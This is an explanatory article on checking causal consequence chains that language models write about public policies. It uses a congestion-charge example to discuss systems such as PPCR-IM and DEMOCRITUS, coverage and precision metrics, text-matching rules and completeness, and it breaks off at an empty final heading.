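# How reliable are chains of policy consequences written by language models, and how can they be checked?

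## What a consequence chain is and how a language model writes one

A consequence chain is a policy followed by a series of effects, each claimed to cause the next. Analysts drew such chains by hand long before language models existed. In 1971 Jerome Glenn devised the futures wheel, which puts a change at the centre of a page and its consequences in rings around it. Government evaluators use a more demanding form, the theory of change. According to the *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's manual on evaluation, a thorough theory of change covers the causal steps from spending to results, the assumptions behind each step and the evidence for those assumptions.

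A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a consequence chain in seconds when someone describes a policy and asks what it will lead to. In its guidance, the UK government lists this among the possible uses of AI in evaluation, since a model may find unintended consequences and long-term impacts that a team would miss. The government also warns that AI tools can produce plausible but false output. False steps in a chain are hard to spot because they read as smoothly as true ones.

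A model asked about a city's decision to charge drivers for entering its centre might answer that traffic will fall, the air will get cleaner as a result, and fewer children will then have asthma attacks. It might add that buses will get more crowded as drivers switch to them, and that the effect on shops is uncertain, since some customers will stay away while others will find the centre more pleasant to visit.

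Each stated effect in this answer is a node, and each claim that one node causes another is a link (some papers call it an edge). When branches split and join, as they soon do here, the chain becomes a consequence graph. To follow an effect in the world, an analyst needs a measurable quantity that tracks it, called an indicator, and a direction label for the expected change: increase, decrease, no effect, or mixed or ambiguous.

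| Node | Comes from | Possible indicator | Direction label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less traffic | The charge | Vehicles entering the centre per day | Decrease |
| Cleaner air | Less traffic | Fine particles per cubic metre of air | Decrease |
| Fewer asthma cases | Cleaner air | Children's visits for acute asthma | Decrease |
| More crowded buses | The charge | Passengers per bus at rush hour | Increase |
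| Uncertain retail sales | The charge | Sales in shops inside the zone | Mixed or ambiguous |

The label "increase" or "decrease" describes how the indicator changes, not whether the change is good. Cleaner air is a "decrease" if the indicator is particles and an "increase" if it is days of clean air. A direct effect, such as less traffic, passes through no other node in the graph, while an indirect effect, such as cleaner air, passes through at least one. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which steps the model includes as well as on what happens in the city. If the model inserts "more people work from home" between the charge and the traffic, less traffic becomes an indirect effect, even though the traffic itself is the same.

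### The city without the charge

Every link is a claim about cause, and a causal effect is a comparison between two versions of the same city at the same time. If Y is an indicator, the effect of the charge on it is

Y(with the charge) − Y(without the charge).

Nobody can measure what would have happened without the policy, which is called the counterfactual. Evaluators have to estimate it from a group or a period that the policy did not affect, as the glossary of the UK government's *Test and Learn* guidance explains. Suppose 100,000 cars a day entered the centre before the charge and 98,000 a year later. If new offices would have raised the number to 108,000 without the charge, then the charge reduced traffic by 10,000 cars a day, five times the 2,000 fall between the two counts. Even if the count had risen to 103,000, the label "decrease" would still be right, because traffic would be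 5,000 cars a day lower than without the charge.

New York shows why this matters. In January 2025 it began charging drivers to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street. The MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026), an anniversary statement from the transport authority that runs the toll, reported traffic down 11 percent, pollution in the zone down 22 percent and sales tax receipts up more than 6 percent. Streetsblog's *How Congestion Pricing Proved the Haters Wrong and Is Changing New York* (2026) gives the same pollution figure and attributes it to Cornell University research on the toll's first six months. Anyone checking the chain above against these numbers would mark the cleaner air as correct and might be tempted to change the label on retail sales to "increase".

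The NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) used a full year of data and reached a different conclusion about air quality. It compared the pollution recorded by the department's monitors with an estimate of what pollution would have been without the toll. The estimate used a control site on the Van Wyck Expressway, a busy highway where planners had expected the toll not to change traffic, and accounted for weather, season and long-term trends. Pollution had been falling across the city for 18 years. In the zone, it held steady or fell slightly from 2024 to 2025, but not significantly more than it would have without the toll.

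The department's explanation is that vehicles produce roughly 14 percent of the city's fine-particle emissions, so a 10 percent cut in traffic removes about 1.4 percent of them, if emissions fall in proportion to traffic. This makes the 22 percent figure hard to attribute to the toll, because removing every vehicle would cut citywide emissions by only about 14 percent. Vehicles' share may well be higher on Manhattan's streets, however.

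Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, also estimated what would have happened without the toll, using a statistical stand-in for New York called a synthetic control. Compared with that estimate, speeds inside the zone rose by 11 percent, while air quality, consumer spending and foot traffic barely changed. So the rise in sales tax receipts may be real and still be little evidence that the toll affected retail sales. For New York, "no effect" looks like a better label for retail sales than "increase", and perhaps for air quality too.

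Simeonova, Currie and colleagues (2021), in *Congestion Pricing, Air Pollution, and Children's Health*, found that Stockholm's congestion tax cut air pollution by 5 to 15 percent and reduced acute asthma attacks among young children. According to SNS's summary of the research, *Air Quality and Children's Health* (2021), Stockholm's pollution fell relative to other Swedish city centres during a trial of the tax, rose somewhat when the trial ended, and fell again for good once the tax became permanent. A background trend would be unlikely to match that timing. The link from less traffic to cleaner air therefore has good support in Stockholm but little in New York, so a chain that doesn't name a city can't be simply right or wrong about it.

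### How many links, and how many years

A second-order effect is one that a policy causes through at least one earlier effect. A long-term effect is one that appears long after the policy starts. A second-order effect can appear quickly, so the two terms don't mean the same thing, though people often use them as if they did.

Second-order effects can appear quickly, as they did after New York introduced its congestion toll. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, studied about 1.6 million emergency medical incidents and compared the two sides of the toll zone's boundary at 60th Street before and after the toll began. Passenger traffic near the boundary fell by roughly 21 percent, and total ambulance travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5 to 6 percent. The toll sped up ambulances indirectly, by reducing traffic, yet the gains "emerged quickly".

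A long-term effect can also be only one link away from the policy. *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, a working paper on the OECD's website, reports that travel demand became more sensitive to the price over the years in Stockholm and less sensitive in Gothenburg. Greater sensitivity means that the same charge keeps more cars away. The extra trips that Stockholm's drivers gave up in later years are therefore a long-term effect that follows directly from the charge.

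Childhood asthma in Stockholm was at least two links beyond the charge. Simeonova and colleagues found that health changed more gradually than pollution, so an evaluation after one year would have missed part of the benefit. If a chain gives only the order of its effects, the reader has to guess when to look for them.

### PPCR-IM, step by step

When asked for a policy's consequences, a chatbot writes a few paragraphs of prose, which are hard to compare across policies. In *PPCR-IM* (Public Policy Consequence Reasoning and Indicator Mapping), Song and Li (2026) describe a system that turns the task into a fixed procedure.

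The procedure starts from a record of one policy, usually a row in a spreadsheet. The record contains a short description of the policy, a list of the indicators that the government highlights, and optional context such as the place, the period and the state of the economy. The graph generator receives the whole record, so its input includes the government's own concerns.

The generator then builds a directed acyclic graph (DAG). "Directed" means that each link points from cause to effect, and "acyclic" means that no path of links leads back to where it began, which rules out feedback loops. The policy is the root. The generator prompts a language model for the policy's consequences, which become layer one, then for the consequences of the nodes in layer one, and repeats this with each new layer. Each node is a short piece of text with a layer number but no date, so a node in layer four may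 describe something that happens next month.

For the congestion charge, layer one might contain "fewer cars enter the centre", "more people take the bus" and "the city collects toll revenue". In layer two, fewer cars might lead to cleaner air, extra passengers to changes in bus crowding, and the revenue to more frequent buses. More frequent buses also affect crowding, but a single chain could show only one of these two routes to it.

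When several parent nodes lead the model to propose similar children, PPCR-IM merges these into one node, links it to all the relevant parents and uses it in later layers. Song and Li give the example of household financial stress, which both fiscal measures and the job market affect. They rightly regard nodes with several parents as essential to a realistic picture of policy.

Merging effects can also introduce errors, because opposite effects can have nearly the same wording. "Buses become more crowded" and "buses become less crowded" differ by one word, and Song and Li do not state how similar two effects must be before the program combines them. If the program merged these two under the first wording, the graph would contain a link from more frequent buses to more crowded ones. If it kept them apart, the graph would contain two contradictory nodes. An analyst could avoid both problems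 by naming the node "bus crowding" and giving each incoming link a sign to show whether the influence increases or decreases crowding, but the links in PPCR-IM have no sign and represent only a hypothesized influence.

Without limits, the graph would soon become too large to read. If every node leads to four new ones, four layers contain 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 effects before any merging. Users therefore set a maximum depth and a maximum number of branches per node. Expansion stops at the depth limit, or earlier if the model proposes nothing new. The limits also restrict which effects can appear. With a maximum depth of two, the graph cannot include an asthma node that would fall in layer three, so its absence is not evidence that the model would have left it out. Users can also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. Because of this randomness, two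 runs on the same policy may well produce different graphs.

A separate module then maps the graph onto 19 fixed social and economic indicators, which Song and Li modelled on World Bank data. For each indicator, the module gives the language model the policy, the relevant nodes and the indicator's definition, and asks whether the policy plausibly affects that indicator. If the model answers yes, the module records which nodes support the answer and labels the effect as an increase, a decrease or ambiguous. A reader can trace any label back to particular nodes, which is impossible when a model names the affected indicators directly from the policy text.

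The fixed list makes it possible to compare a tax reform with a road toll on the same indicators, but it suits some policies poorly. The indicators cover areas such as growth, employment, debt and social spending, while a congestion charge mainly affects traffic speeds and perhaps children's lung health. The labels do not show the size of a change, so a 1 percent fall in pollution and a 22 percent fall would both be labelled "decrease". There is also no label for "no effect", so if the model does not flag an indicator, readers cannot tell whether the policy leaves it unchanged or the model missed the connection.

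The system never consults data on what similar policies did. An indicator only has to be plausible to be included, and the model that wrote the graph can also judge plausibility. Song and Li themselves call the outputs "hypothesis-level guidance, not causal predictions" and report that some nodes are generic or weakly justified.

### Graphs without a starting policy

PPCR-IM starts from one policy and works outwards, whereas DEMOCRITUS, the system described in *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (Mahadevan, 2025), gathers causal statements about a whole field and then joins them up. A language model splits broad topics, such as macroeconomics, banking or unemployment, into several levels of subtopics. For each one, it writes causal questions and short statements of the form "X causes Y". The program turns every statement into a triple of cause, relation and effect, and the triples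 form a graph. It then arranges the graph on a map, with related variables close together, and stores it. A run on economics covered 7,004 topics and produced a map of almost 35,000 variables. It took about 16 hours on a single desktop computer, nearly all of it spent on calls to the language model.

When following a policy through several steps, whether the statements connect matters more than how many there are. In DEMOCRITUS, each distinct string of text becomes its own node. One worked example contains both "price of gold rises" and "higher gold prices", which any reader would treat as the same event, but a path that reaches one cannot continue from the other. This can leave a graph in many pieces. The biology graph has 36,720 nodes but only 21,621 links. Each link reduces the number of separate pieces by at most one, so the graph has at least 15,099 pieces, the largest of which contains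 153 nodes. PPCR-IM's merging addresses this problem, though it carries risks.

Exact matches can also cause errors. Suppose one statement, about Stockholm, is that less traffic leads to cleaner air, and another, about a heavily polluted city, is that cleaner air leads to far fewer asthma attacks. Both contain the node "cleaner air", so the graph links less traffic to far fewer asthma attacks, which may not be true in either city. *PROMETHEUS* (Mahadevan, 2026) addresses this weakness with a successor system of the same name. The system ties each claim to its source document and its context, such as a population or a period. It keeps many local models instead of one merged graph and records conflicts between them. For congestion charges and air quality, it would keep the findings from Stockholm and New York side by side.

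Mahadevan states that nobody has yet checked DEMOCRITUS's links against numerical data or experiments, and he calls its graphs "hypothesis spaces" and "narrative maps". He also warns that the program may make false statements look coherent by arranging them neatly.

### What to ask of a finished chain

A reader of a finished chain may want to know whether it is complete. For a congestion charge, a reasonable test is whether the chain includes faster ambulances, because Chikish and colleagues argue that cost-benefit analyses leave them out, and a model trained on such analyses could easily do the same. PPCR-IM's average score of 0.90 for recovering the indicators that governments had named is relevant to one part of completeness, but not to any of the questions below.

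Judging whether the links are real requires causal support, meaning evidence beyond plausibility that a link holds in the setting at hand. Listing more effects does not provide this evidence. A chain can also include a real link but get its direction wrong. For example, it might predict that a charge will make buses more crowded, but crowding will fall if the city spends the revenue on enough new buses.

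Some models attach a confidence to each effect, such as "80 percent likely". That number is meaningful only if about 80 percent of the effects given it turn out as stated. Forecasters call this match calibration, and it can't be judged from how fluently a model writes.

A chain can also be checked against what happened, but only after the events, and as with any causal claim, this requires estimating what would have happened without the policy. Asthma attacks might fall after a charge because clinics began handing out better inhalers, so the forecast would be correct even though the chain behind it was wrong. Or every link might be sound, but wildfire smoke could still send more children to hospital than the year before.

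## Coverage: scoring a chain against a list of indicators

An evaluator can score a chain long before any of its effects could have happened, by listing the indicators that the policy ought to affect and counting how many the model flagged. The score takes little work to compute and works the same way for a tax reform as for a road toll, but a model can raise its score without making better predictions.

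The list can come from two places. Government documents name certain indicators as targets or concerns of the policy, and these are the expected indicators. Experts can also judge which indicators the policy affects, whatever the government wrote. The ones that experts pick and the government left out are the overlooked indicators. Let G be the set of expected indicators, O the set of overlooked ones and F the set that the model flags. Then

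coverage = |F ∩ G| / |G|

discovery rate = |F ∩ O| / |O|

where F ∩ G means the indicators that are in both sets and the vertical bars mean "the number of". Neither formula penalizes a wrong flag. For that an evaluator needs precision, the share of the flags that are right:

precision = |F ∩ A| / |F|

Here A is the set of indicators that the policy really affects. In practice it is the set that experts believe the policy affects.

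### A congestion charge and 19 indicators

Suppose a city plans a congestion charge and keeps a list of 19 indicators. The government has named four of them: vehicles entering the centre, traffic speed, fine particles and money for public transport. Experts agree that the charge affects these four, and they add five more: children's asthma visits, ambulance travel times, bus crowding, street noise and road injuries. The charge does not affect the other ten, which include school enrolment and voter turnout.

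A model flags eight indicators. It finds vehicles, speed and particles but misses the transport money, so its coverage is 3/4, or 0.75. It finds asthma, crowding and noise but misses ambulances and injuries, so its discovery rate is 3/5, or 0.60. It also wrongly flags school enrolment and voter turnout, so six of its eight flags are right and its precision is 0.75.

A second model flags all 19 indicators. Its coverage and discovery rate are both 1.0, and its precision is 9/19, or 0.47. Its answer is useless to the city because it would have been the same for a completely different policy.

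A model that flags everything is easy to notice, but milder over-flagging is harder to see. A program that picks 15 of the 19 indicators at random will, on average, catch 15/19 of any group of them. Its coverage and discovery rate therefore both average 0.79, which is higher than the first model's scores.

| Method | Flags | Coverage | Discovery rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
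| Random draw of 8 (average) | 8 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Random draw of 15 (average) | 15 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Flag everything | 19 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

A coverage score therefore means little without the precision and the score that random flagging would get at the same rate. Randomly flagging a share q of the list gives an average coverage and an average discovery rate of q. Its average precision is the share of the list that the policy affects. The first model beats a random draw of eight on all three measures. But about one random draw in 18 would contain at least six affected indicators, so an evaluator needs to test many policies.

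### The PPCR-IM evaluation

Song and Li tested PPCR-IM on the records of 1,027 policies, which they call episodes. About 41 percent of the policies come from the United States, 34 percent from Japan, 23 percent from European countries and 2 percent from elsewhere.

Every episode has two reference sets drawn from the same 19 indicators. The government focus set contains the indicators that the government emphasized in its official communication. The relevance set contains the indicators that expert annotators judged to be materially affected by the policy, whether or not the government had emphasized them. Song and Li do not report how many experts took part or how often they agreed.

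For comparison, two general language models, OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and ByteDance's Doubao, predicted the affected indicators from the policy text without building a graph. The table gives the average score over all episodes, with the lowest and highest episode scores in brackets.

| System | Coverage | Discovery rate | Focus ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPCR-IM | 0.902 (0.71–0.96) | 0.603 (0.18–0.67) | 1.356 (0.89–1.52) |
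| GPT 5.1 | 0.851 (0.68–0.94) | 0.352 (0.15–0.58) | 1.098 (0.86–1.41) |
| Doubao | 0.803 (0.62–0.91) | 0.291 (0.12–0.51) | 1.023 (0.81–1.33) |

The third measure, the model-government focus ratio, compares the system's coverage with the government's on a common subset of indicators. Song and Li give no formula for it. A natural reading is the number of affected indicators the model flags divided by the number the government named. In the congestion example, the ratio is 6/4 = 1.5 for the first model and 9/4 = 2.25 for the model that flags everything.

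On that reading, a policy's focus ratio equals its coverage plus the product of its discovery rate and |O|/|G|. The published averages fit this quite well. All three systems faced the same policies, so solving for |O|/|G| should give similar values, and it gives 0.75 for PPCR-IM, 0.70 for GPT 5.1 and 0.76 for Doubao. If this reading is right, the focus ratio adds almost nothing to coverage and discovery rate, and extra flags raise all three scores.

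### Better reasoning or more flags?

PPCR-IM outscores GPT 5.1 by a small margin on coverage and a large one on discovery. This could be because it reasons better about indirect effects, or just because it flags more indicators.

Suppose each indicator that GPT 5.1 left unflagged were flagged at random with a probability of 0.39, without reading the policy. On average, coverage would rise from 0.851 to 0.851 + 0.39 × 0.149 = 0.909, and the discovery rate would rise from 0.352 to 0.352 + 0.39 × 0.648 = 0.605. PPCR-IM scored 0.902 on coverage and 0.603 on discovery rate.

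This means that nobody can tell from the published scores whether the graph helped, though it is no evidence that PPCR-IM flags at random. Precision would help answer that question, but Song and Li don't report it. On the congestion list above, PPCR-IM's average scores would mean about 6.6 correct flags. Its precision would be 1.0 if it flagged none of the ten unaffected indicators and 0.40 if it flagged them all.

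PPCR-IM may flag too many indicators, because the experts judged whether a policy *materially* affects an indicator, while the model is prompted to judge whether the policy *plausibly* affects it. A congestion charge could plausibly affect employment, through shops in the centre or jobs at the toll operator, without changing it materially.

Leakage may also have inflated the coverage score. The graph generator's input includes the government focus indicators, and coverage measures how many of those same indicators the system flags. If the list was included during the test, the input contained the answers. That could easily explain PPCR-IM's lead of 0.05 over GPT 5.1, which apparently received only the policy text. Coverage of 0.90 rather than 1.0 doesn't rule out leakage, because a separate module flags the indicators after the generator has built the graph. Rerunning the test with the focus-indicator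 column of the spreadsheet empty would show whether leakage explains the lead. The discovery rate is less vulnerable to leakage, since by definition that column doesn't contain the overlooked indicators.

Some of the gap could also come from the model rather than the graph. PPCR-IM's settings include an option for DeepSeek's API, so the model inside PPCR-IM may be neither GPT 5.1 nor Doubao. Running GPT 5.1 inside PPCR-IM would separate the two effects.

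The maximum coverage of 0.96 is also hard to explain. A policy can have at most 19 expected indicators, so the largest possible proportion below 1 is 18/19, or 0.947. It is also odd that no policy reached 1.0. If a policy has four expected indicators and the system finds each one independently with a probability of 0.9, it will find all four about two times in three. Hundreds of the 1,027 policies should then have perfect scores. Partial credit, weights for importance or an average over several runs could all produce a maximum of 0.96, but Song and Li describe the score as a proportion. It is therefore unclear what the 0.902 is an average of. They state that they have released the code and the data, so someone could recompute it.

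### Credit for repeating the government

Even if coverage were scored without error, it would measure agreement with a government, and governments can be wrong about their own policies. New York's health department, for example, found no significant effect of the toll on fine particles. Suppose the experts in the congestion example agree and remove fine particles from the affected indicators. The first model's coverage stays at 0.75 because the government still named fine particles, but its precision drops from 0.75 to 0.625. If the model had correctly left them out, its coverage would have fallen to 0.50.

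Coverage also doesn't measure whether the predicted direction of change is right. A model that predicts the charge will increase traffic gets the same credit as one that predicts a decrease. Song and Li do not report the accuracy of PPCR-IM's direction labels.

They say their scores test how well the system "replicates and extends the indicator focus observed in government documents", and they warn that both reference sets may reflect subjective or institutional priorities. Since they offer the outputs only as hypotheses for experts to verify, high coverage and discovery are worth some loss of precision. An analyst can dismiss "voter turnout" in a few seconds, but nobody will look into asthma if the system leaves it out. Precision still determines how much the experts have to verify, and at 0.40 they would spend most of their time discarding flags.

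### What precision looks like on a similar task

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) did measure wrong flags in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, on a task much like PPCR-IM's. Their dataset, PolicyCast, consists of policies about AI, and for each one a model has to pick the affected stakeholders from a fixed list.

On a list of 12 broad categories, the open model Qwen2.5-72B found 90 percent of the affected ones, which happens to match PPCR-IM's coverage. Its F1 score was only 0.40. F1 combines precision P and recall R, the share of affected items that the model finds, as 2PR/(P + R). Solving for P gives

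P = (0.40 × 0.90) / (2 × 0.90 − 0.40) = 0.26.

About three of every four flags were wrong. A typical policy affected around two of the 12 categories, and the model flagged around seven.

The researchers then added similar earlier policies to the prompt, along with the categories those policies had affected. F1 rose to 0.43, while recall fell to 0.79. The answers had improved slightly by F1, but a table of coverage alone would have shown them getting worse.

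A second test, with 34 narrower roles such as "chipmakers", bears more directly on PPCR-IM's design. Only 14 percent of policy-role pairs counted as affected, so flagging every role for every policy would give an F1 of 2 × 0.14 / 1.14, or 0.25. Le and colleagues first had three models play one role at a time and answer whether the policy materially affected it. The F1 scores were 0.25, 0.26 and 0.28, hardly better than flagging everything. When given all 34 roles in a single prompt and asked to choose among them, the same models scored between 0.31 and 0.39. The researchers attribute the improvement to the full list, which lets a model compare the candidates.

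PPCR-IM's mapping module also handles one indicator at a time, but the parallel is imperfect. PPCR-IM involves no role-play, and a model playing a chipmaker may be quick to call itself affected. The three models in this test are also weak by the standards of late 2026. The reference labels came from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which extracted them from published expert analyses. A role that no analyst mentioned counted as unaffected, so some of the flags scored as wrong may have been right. Still, the result is a good reason to try PPCR-IM with all 19 indicators in one prompt.

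Training on examples helped more than anything else in the study. Qwen2.5-7B, about a tenth the size of Qwen2.5-72B, went from an F1 of 0.10 to 0.62 on the 12 categories after training on 631 earlier records. Perhaps much of the skill is knowing how large an effect must be before experts count it, which the word "materially" in a prompt doesn't convey.

People find that threshold difficult too. Two annotators labelled 90 organization-policy pairs as benefit, harm, neutral or uncertain, and agreed on 65 (72 percent). Only 2 of their 25 disagreements were between benefit and harm. In the other 23, at least one annotator had chosen "neutral" or "uncertain". So they disagreed mostly about whether there was a clear effect at all, and coverage and discovery depend on that judgment. Without a similar agreement figure for PPCR-IM's experts, we can't tell whether a discovery rate of 0.603 is close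 to what a second panel of experts would achieve or far below it.

### Matching free text to the list

PPCR-IM's fixed list means the evaluator doesn't have to match free text to indicators. A chatbot that writes freely about the congestion charge may answer that "kids will breathe easier", and somebody has to decide whether this covers "children's visits for acute asthma". Any score for free text depends on the matching rule, and the choice of rule can affect the score more than the choice of model.

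In *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media*, Jeong, Vishnubhatla and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by telling the models which variables they could use. The models read posts about Hurricanes Irma and Harvey and drew graphs of causes and effects. The researchers compared these with reference graphs, in which they had kept only the links that official post-storm reports supported. Node recall, which is equivalent to coverage, is the share of the reference nodes that appear in the model's graph. GPT-5.5 reached 1.00 for Irma and 0.83 for Harvey, compared with 0.30 for randomly generated graphs.

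Jeong and colleagues then replaced the posts with ones that had no information about the disasters and disabled web search. GPT-5.5 still recalled 60% of the nodes for Irma and 50% for Harvey. It could draw on information about hurricanes from its training, and the list of variables was a hint about what to include. The same control would work for policies. An evaluator could give a model the 19 indicators, describe the policy only as "a transport policy", and measure how much of the model's coverage remained.

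#### Similarity scores

When the answer has to stay in free text, the matching rule that takes the least effort uses embeddings. A program turns each phrase into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and computes the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, and the evaluator counts any pair with a cosine above a chosen threshold as a match.

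Liu, Yang and Jalali (2025), in *Measuring Similarity in Causal Graphs*, tried this on a small graph about a school. They renamed the node "student enrollment" and measured how similar the graph remained to the original. The score was 0.95 with "number of students", which seems fair, but still 0.73 with "number of ice creams". It was also 0.95 with "student demand", although a popular school may have far more applicants than pupils. No threshold on this score can therefore accept "number of students" and reject "student demand".

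Similarity scores are particularly poor at separating opposites. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences about research grants had a similarity of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 when one was negated. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the usual definition of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. A stricter threshold may not help. Tosun and Ezerceli (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, grouped millions of Turkish terms by meaning and found that raising the threshold often failed to keep opposites apart, so they trained a separate classifier to distinguish synonyms from antonyms.

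This is harmless for a list of indicators, because a rise and a fall in bus crowding match the same indicator. It matters when the list contains effects, such as "fewer asthma attacks", because a chain that predicts more asthma attacks could then get credit for predicting fewer. As with merged nodes, the remedy is to leave the direction out of the name and score it separately.

#### One node, several matches

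The scorer must also decide whether a single node may match several items on the list. Suppose the list contains cleaner air, less noise and fewer asthma attacks, and a chain has just one relevant node, "the city becomes healthier and more pleasant". If the scorer matches each item to the closest node, this vague node could cover all three, for a coverage of 1.0, whereas if each node may match only one item, coverage is at most 0.33.

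Researchers use both kinds of rule. *InsightFlow* (2026), which turns therapy conversations into causal graphs, averages best-match similarity scores between a generated graph and a human one. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) compares safety arguments written by people with those written by GPT-4o, and pairs each node with at most one other. One-to-one matching is the better default for consequence chains because best-match scoring gives the most credit to the vaguest nodes.

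#### A language model as the judge

A language model can also do the matching, with instructions that account for vagueness. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) collected 292 academic papers that each contained a causal diagram, removed the diagrams, and had models reconstruct them from the text. A judge model then rated each node as a strong match, a weak match or no match, and noted whether it was broader or narrower than its counterpart. The researchers had found that simple code for correcting node names tended to merge distinct quantities such as GDP and GNP, which would be a serious error in a list of economic indicators.

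Under the main scoring rule, Claude Opus 4.5 had a node precision of 0.972. That rule gave full credit for anything the paper's text supported, even if the diagram left it out, and partial credit for near misses. When the researchers scored the same graphs yes or no against the diagram alone, node precision fell to 0.603 and link precision fell from 0.853 to 0.350. Much of the drop probably comes from ignoring the text, since the yes-or-no rule still accepted weak matches. An effect that the text supports and the diagram omits may be sound, so neither figure is the "true" precision. But a reader who saw only 0.972 would badly overestimate how closely the model had reproduced the diagram.

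Scores also depend on the judge. Saklad and colleagues found that DeepSeek v3.2 scored the same answers about 0.12 higher than Gemini 3 Flash did, although the two judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.90. That gap is more than twice PPCR-IM's lead over GPT 5.1 on coverage, so scores from different judges aren't directly comparable.

Search researchers score long answers against a list of facts that a good answer should contain. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) compares automatic and human scoring by having GPT-4o and human assessors check the same answers to 36 questions against the same lists. GPT-4o judged 27.2 percent of the facts fully present and another 18.7 percent partly present, so the answers covered 27 or 46 percent of the list, depending on whether partial matches counted. The human assessors judged 35.6 percent fully present and 6.6 percent partly present, which gives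 36 or 42 percent. GPT-4o was therefore stricter than the assessors about full matches but slightly more generous when partial matches counted.

When a model also wrote the lists, the automatic scores still ranked whole systems much as people did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. Across individual answers, the correlation was only 0.33, and it rose to 0.60 when people edited the lists and the model did only the matching. Automatic matching can probably show which of two systems covers more over a thousand policies, but a city official with a single chain about a congestion charge needs a person to read it.

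The strictest rule comes from *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), which describes an evaluation of automatically written reports. A sentence covers a fact on the list only if it mentions the fact and its cited sources support the sentence. Assessors found that 9,485 of 24,399 sentences met the first condition for at least one fact. Under this rule, a chain would get credit for asthma only if it cited evidence for the effect, such as the research on Stockholm's congestion tax. PPCR-IM's coverage would be zero because its flags refer only to nodes in its own graph.

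## Completeness: effects that are on nobody's list

A model can score 1.0 on coverage and still miss much of what a policy does, because the people who wrote the list of effects may have missed the same things. For example, according to Chikish and colleagues, cost-benefit analyses ignore faster ambulances. If an evaluator took the list from those analyses, a model that also omitted faster ambulances would lose no marks.

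Completeness is the share of all a policy's real effects that a chain contains. Let E be the set of every effect that the policy really has and F the set that the model lists. Then

completeness = |F ∩ E| / |E|

Experts can work out the numerator one effect at a time, but nobody can count the denominator because E includes effects that no one has thought of. The discovery rate doesn't solve this, since it covers only the overlooked indicators that experts have already named.

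E also has no fixed size. "Less traffic" can be one effect or a hundred, depending on whether the evaluator counts it once for the whole city or separately for each street. Persuading a single commuter to buy a bicycle is an effect of a charge, but one too small to matter. Before measuring completeness, someone has to decide how finely to divide the effects, which ones are too small to count, and how many years to include.

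### Effects nobody could foresee and effects nobody looked for

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton asked why actions often have results that nobody expected. Part of his answer was ignorance, since the knowledge needed for a forecast may not exist yet. He also described people who could have known better. Some assume that what worked before will work again. Others want the intended result so badly that they never consider other effects, or hold values that make the consequences seem irrelevant.

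A planner who designed a congestion charge in 1995 could hardly have predicted that ride-hailing apps would one day fill the zone with cars waiting for passengers, so it would be unfair to mark down a list from 1995 for leaving this out. It would be fair to mark it down for omitting faster ambulances, which anyone who had seen an ambulance stuck in traffic could have predicted. Completeness should therefore be measured against the effects that a well-informed person could have foreseen at the time. A model could help most with these effects, because asking it about matters outside the transport department's remit takes little effort.

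Merton added that a public prediction can prevent what it predicts. If a chain lists crowded buses as a consequence and the city buys more buses in response, the crowding may never happen. The prediction still belonged on the list, so an evaluator who crosses off every effect that did not happen will penalize some of the most useful items.

### Lists from outside the government

One way to find missing effects is to compare the model's list with one from people who had no part in the policy. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) took their list from the news. They studied the harms of AI technologies rather than the effects of public policies, and their models are now several generations old, but the same design would work for a congestion charge.

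The researchers collected 91,930 articles about AI from 266 news sites in 30 countries. GPT-3.5 wrote a neutral description of the technology in each article and a summary of any negative impacts. A topic-modelling program sorted the impacts into ten groups, which the researchers gave labels such as "privacy", "economic impacts" and "security". Four models received 514 of the descriptions and wrote one negative impact for each. GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct worked from a prompt alone, while GPT-3 and Mistral-7B had first been trained by the researchers on about 32,000 descriptions paired with impacts from the news.

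The researchers graded the answers for coherence, detail, relevance and plausibility. They rated 99 percent of GPT-4's answers "very plausible", but its 514 answers missed two of the ten groups, the safety of autonomous systems and the problems of AI-generated content. Mistral-7B-Instruct also missed two groups. The trained models covered all ten, although 9 percent of Mistral-7B's answers and 15 percent of GPT-3's were not negative impacts. The researchers judged no answer from any model implausible, so checking plausibility alone would not have revealed the gaps.

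GPT-4 missed two of the ten groups, but those two made up only 3.1 percent of the impacts in the test articles, or about 16 of the 514. Each model also gave just one answer per technology, so the study measured only first answers. If the researchers had asked for ten harms per technology, GPT-4 might well have mentioned both groups.

The trained models also had an unfair advantage, because their training data and the ten groups came from the same body of news. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which describes a database of air accidents, reports a similar problem. Its compilers had planned to check the database against two well-known accident lists, but the database already included both, so they dropped the plan. A list of congestion-charge effects taken from newspapers would likewise give an unfair advantage to any model trained on those newspapers, and most large models have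 trained on a great deal of news. Newspapers also leave out some effects. Allaham and Diakopoulos note that research on AI's harms discusses alienation and loss of agency, which don't appear in their ten groups.

#### Models against people

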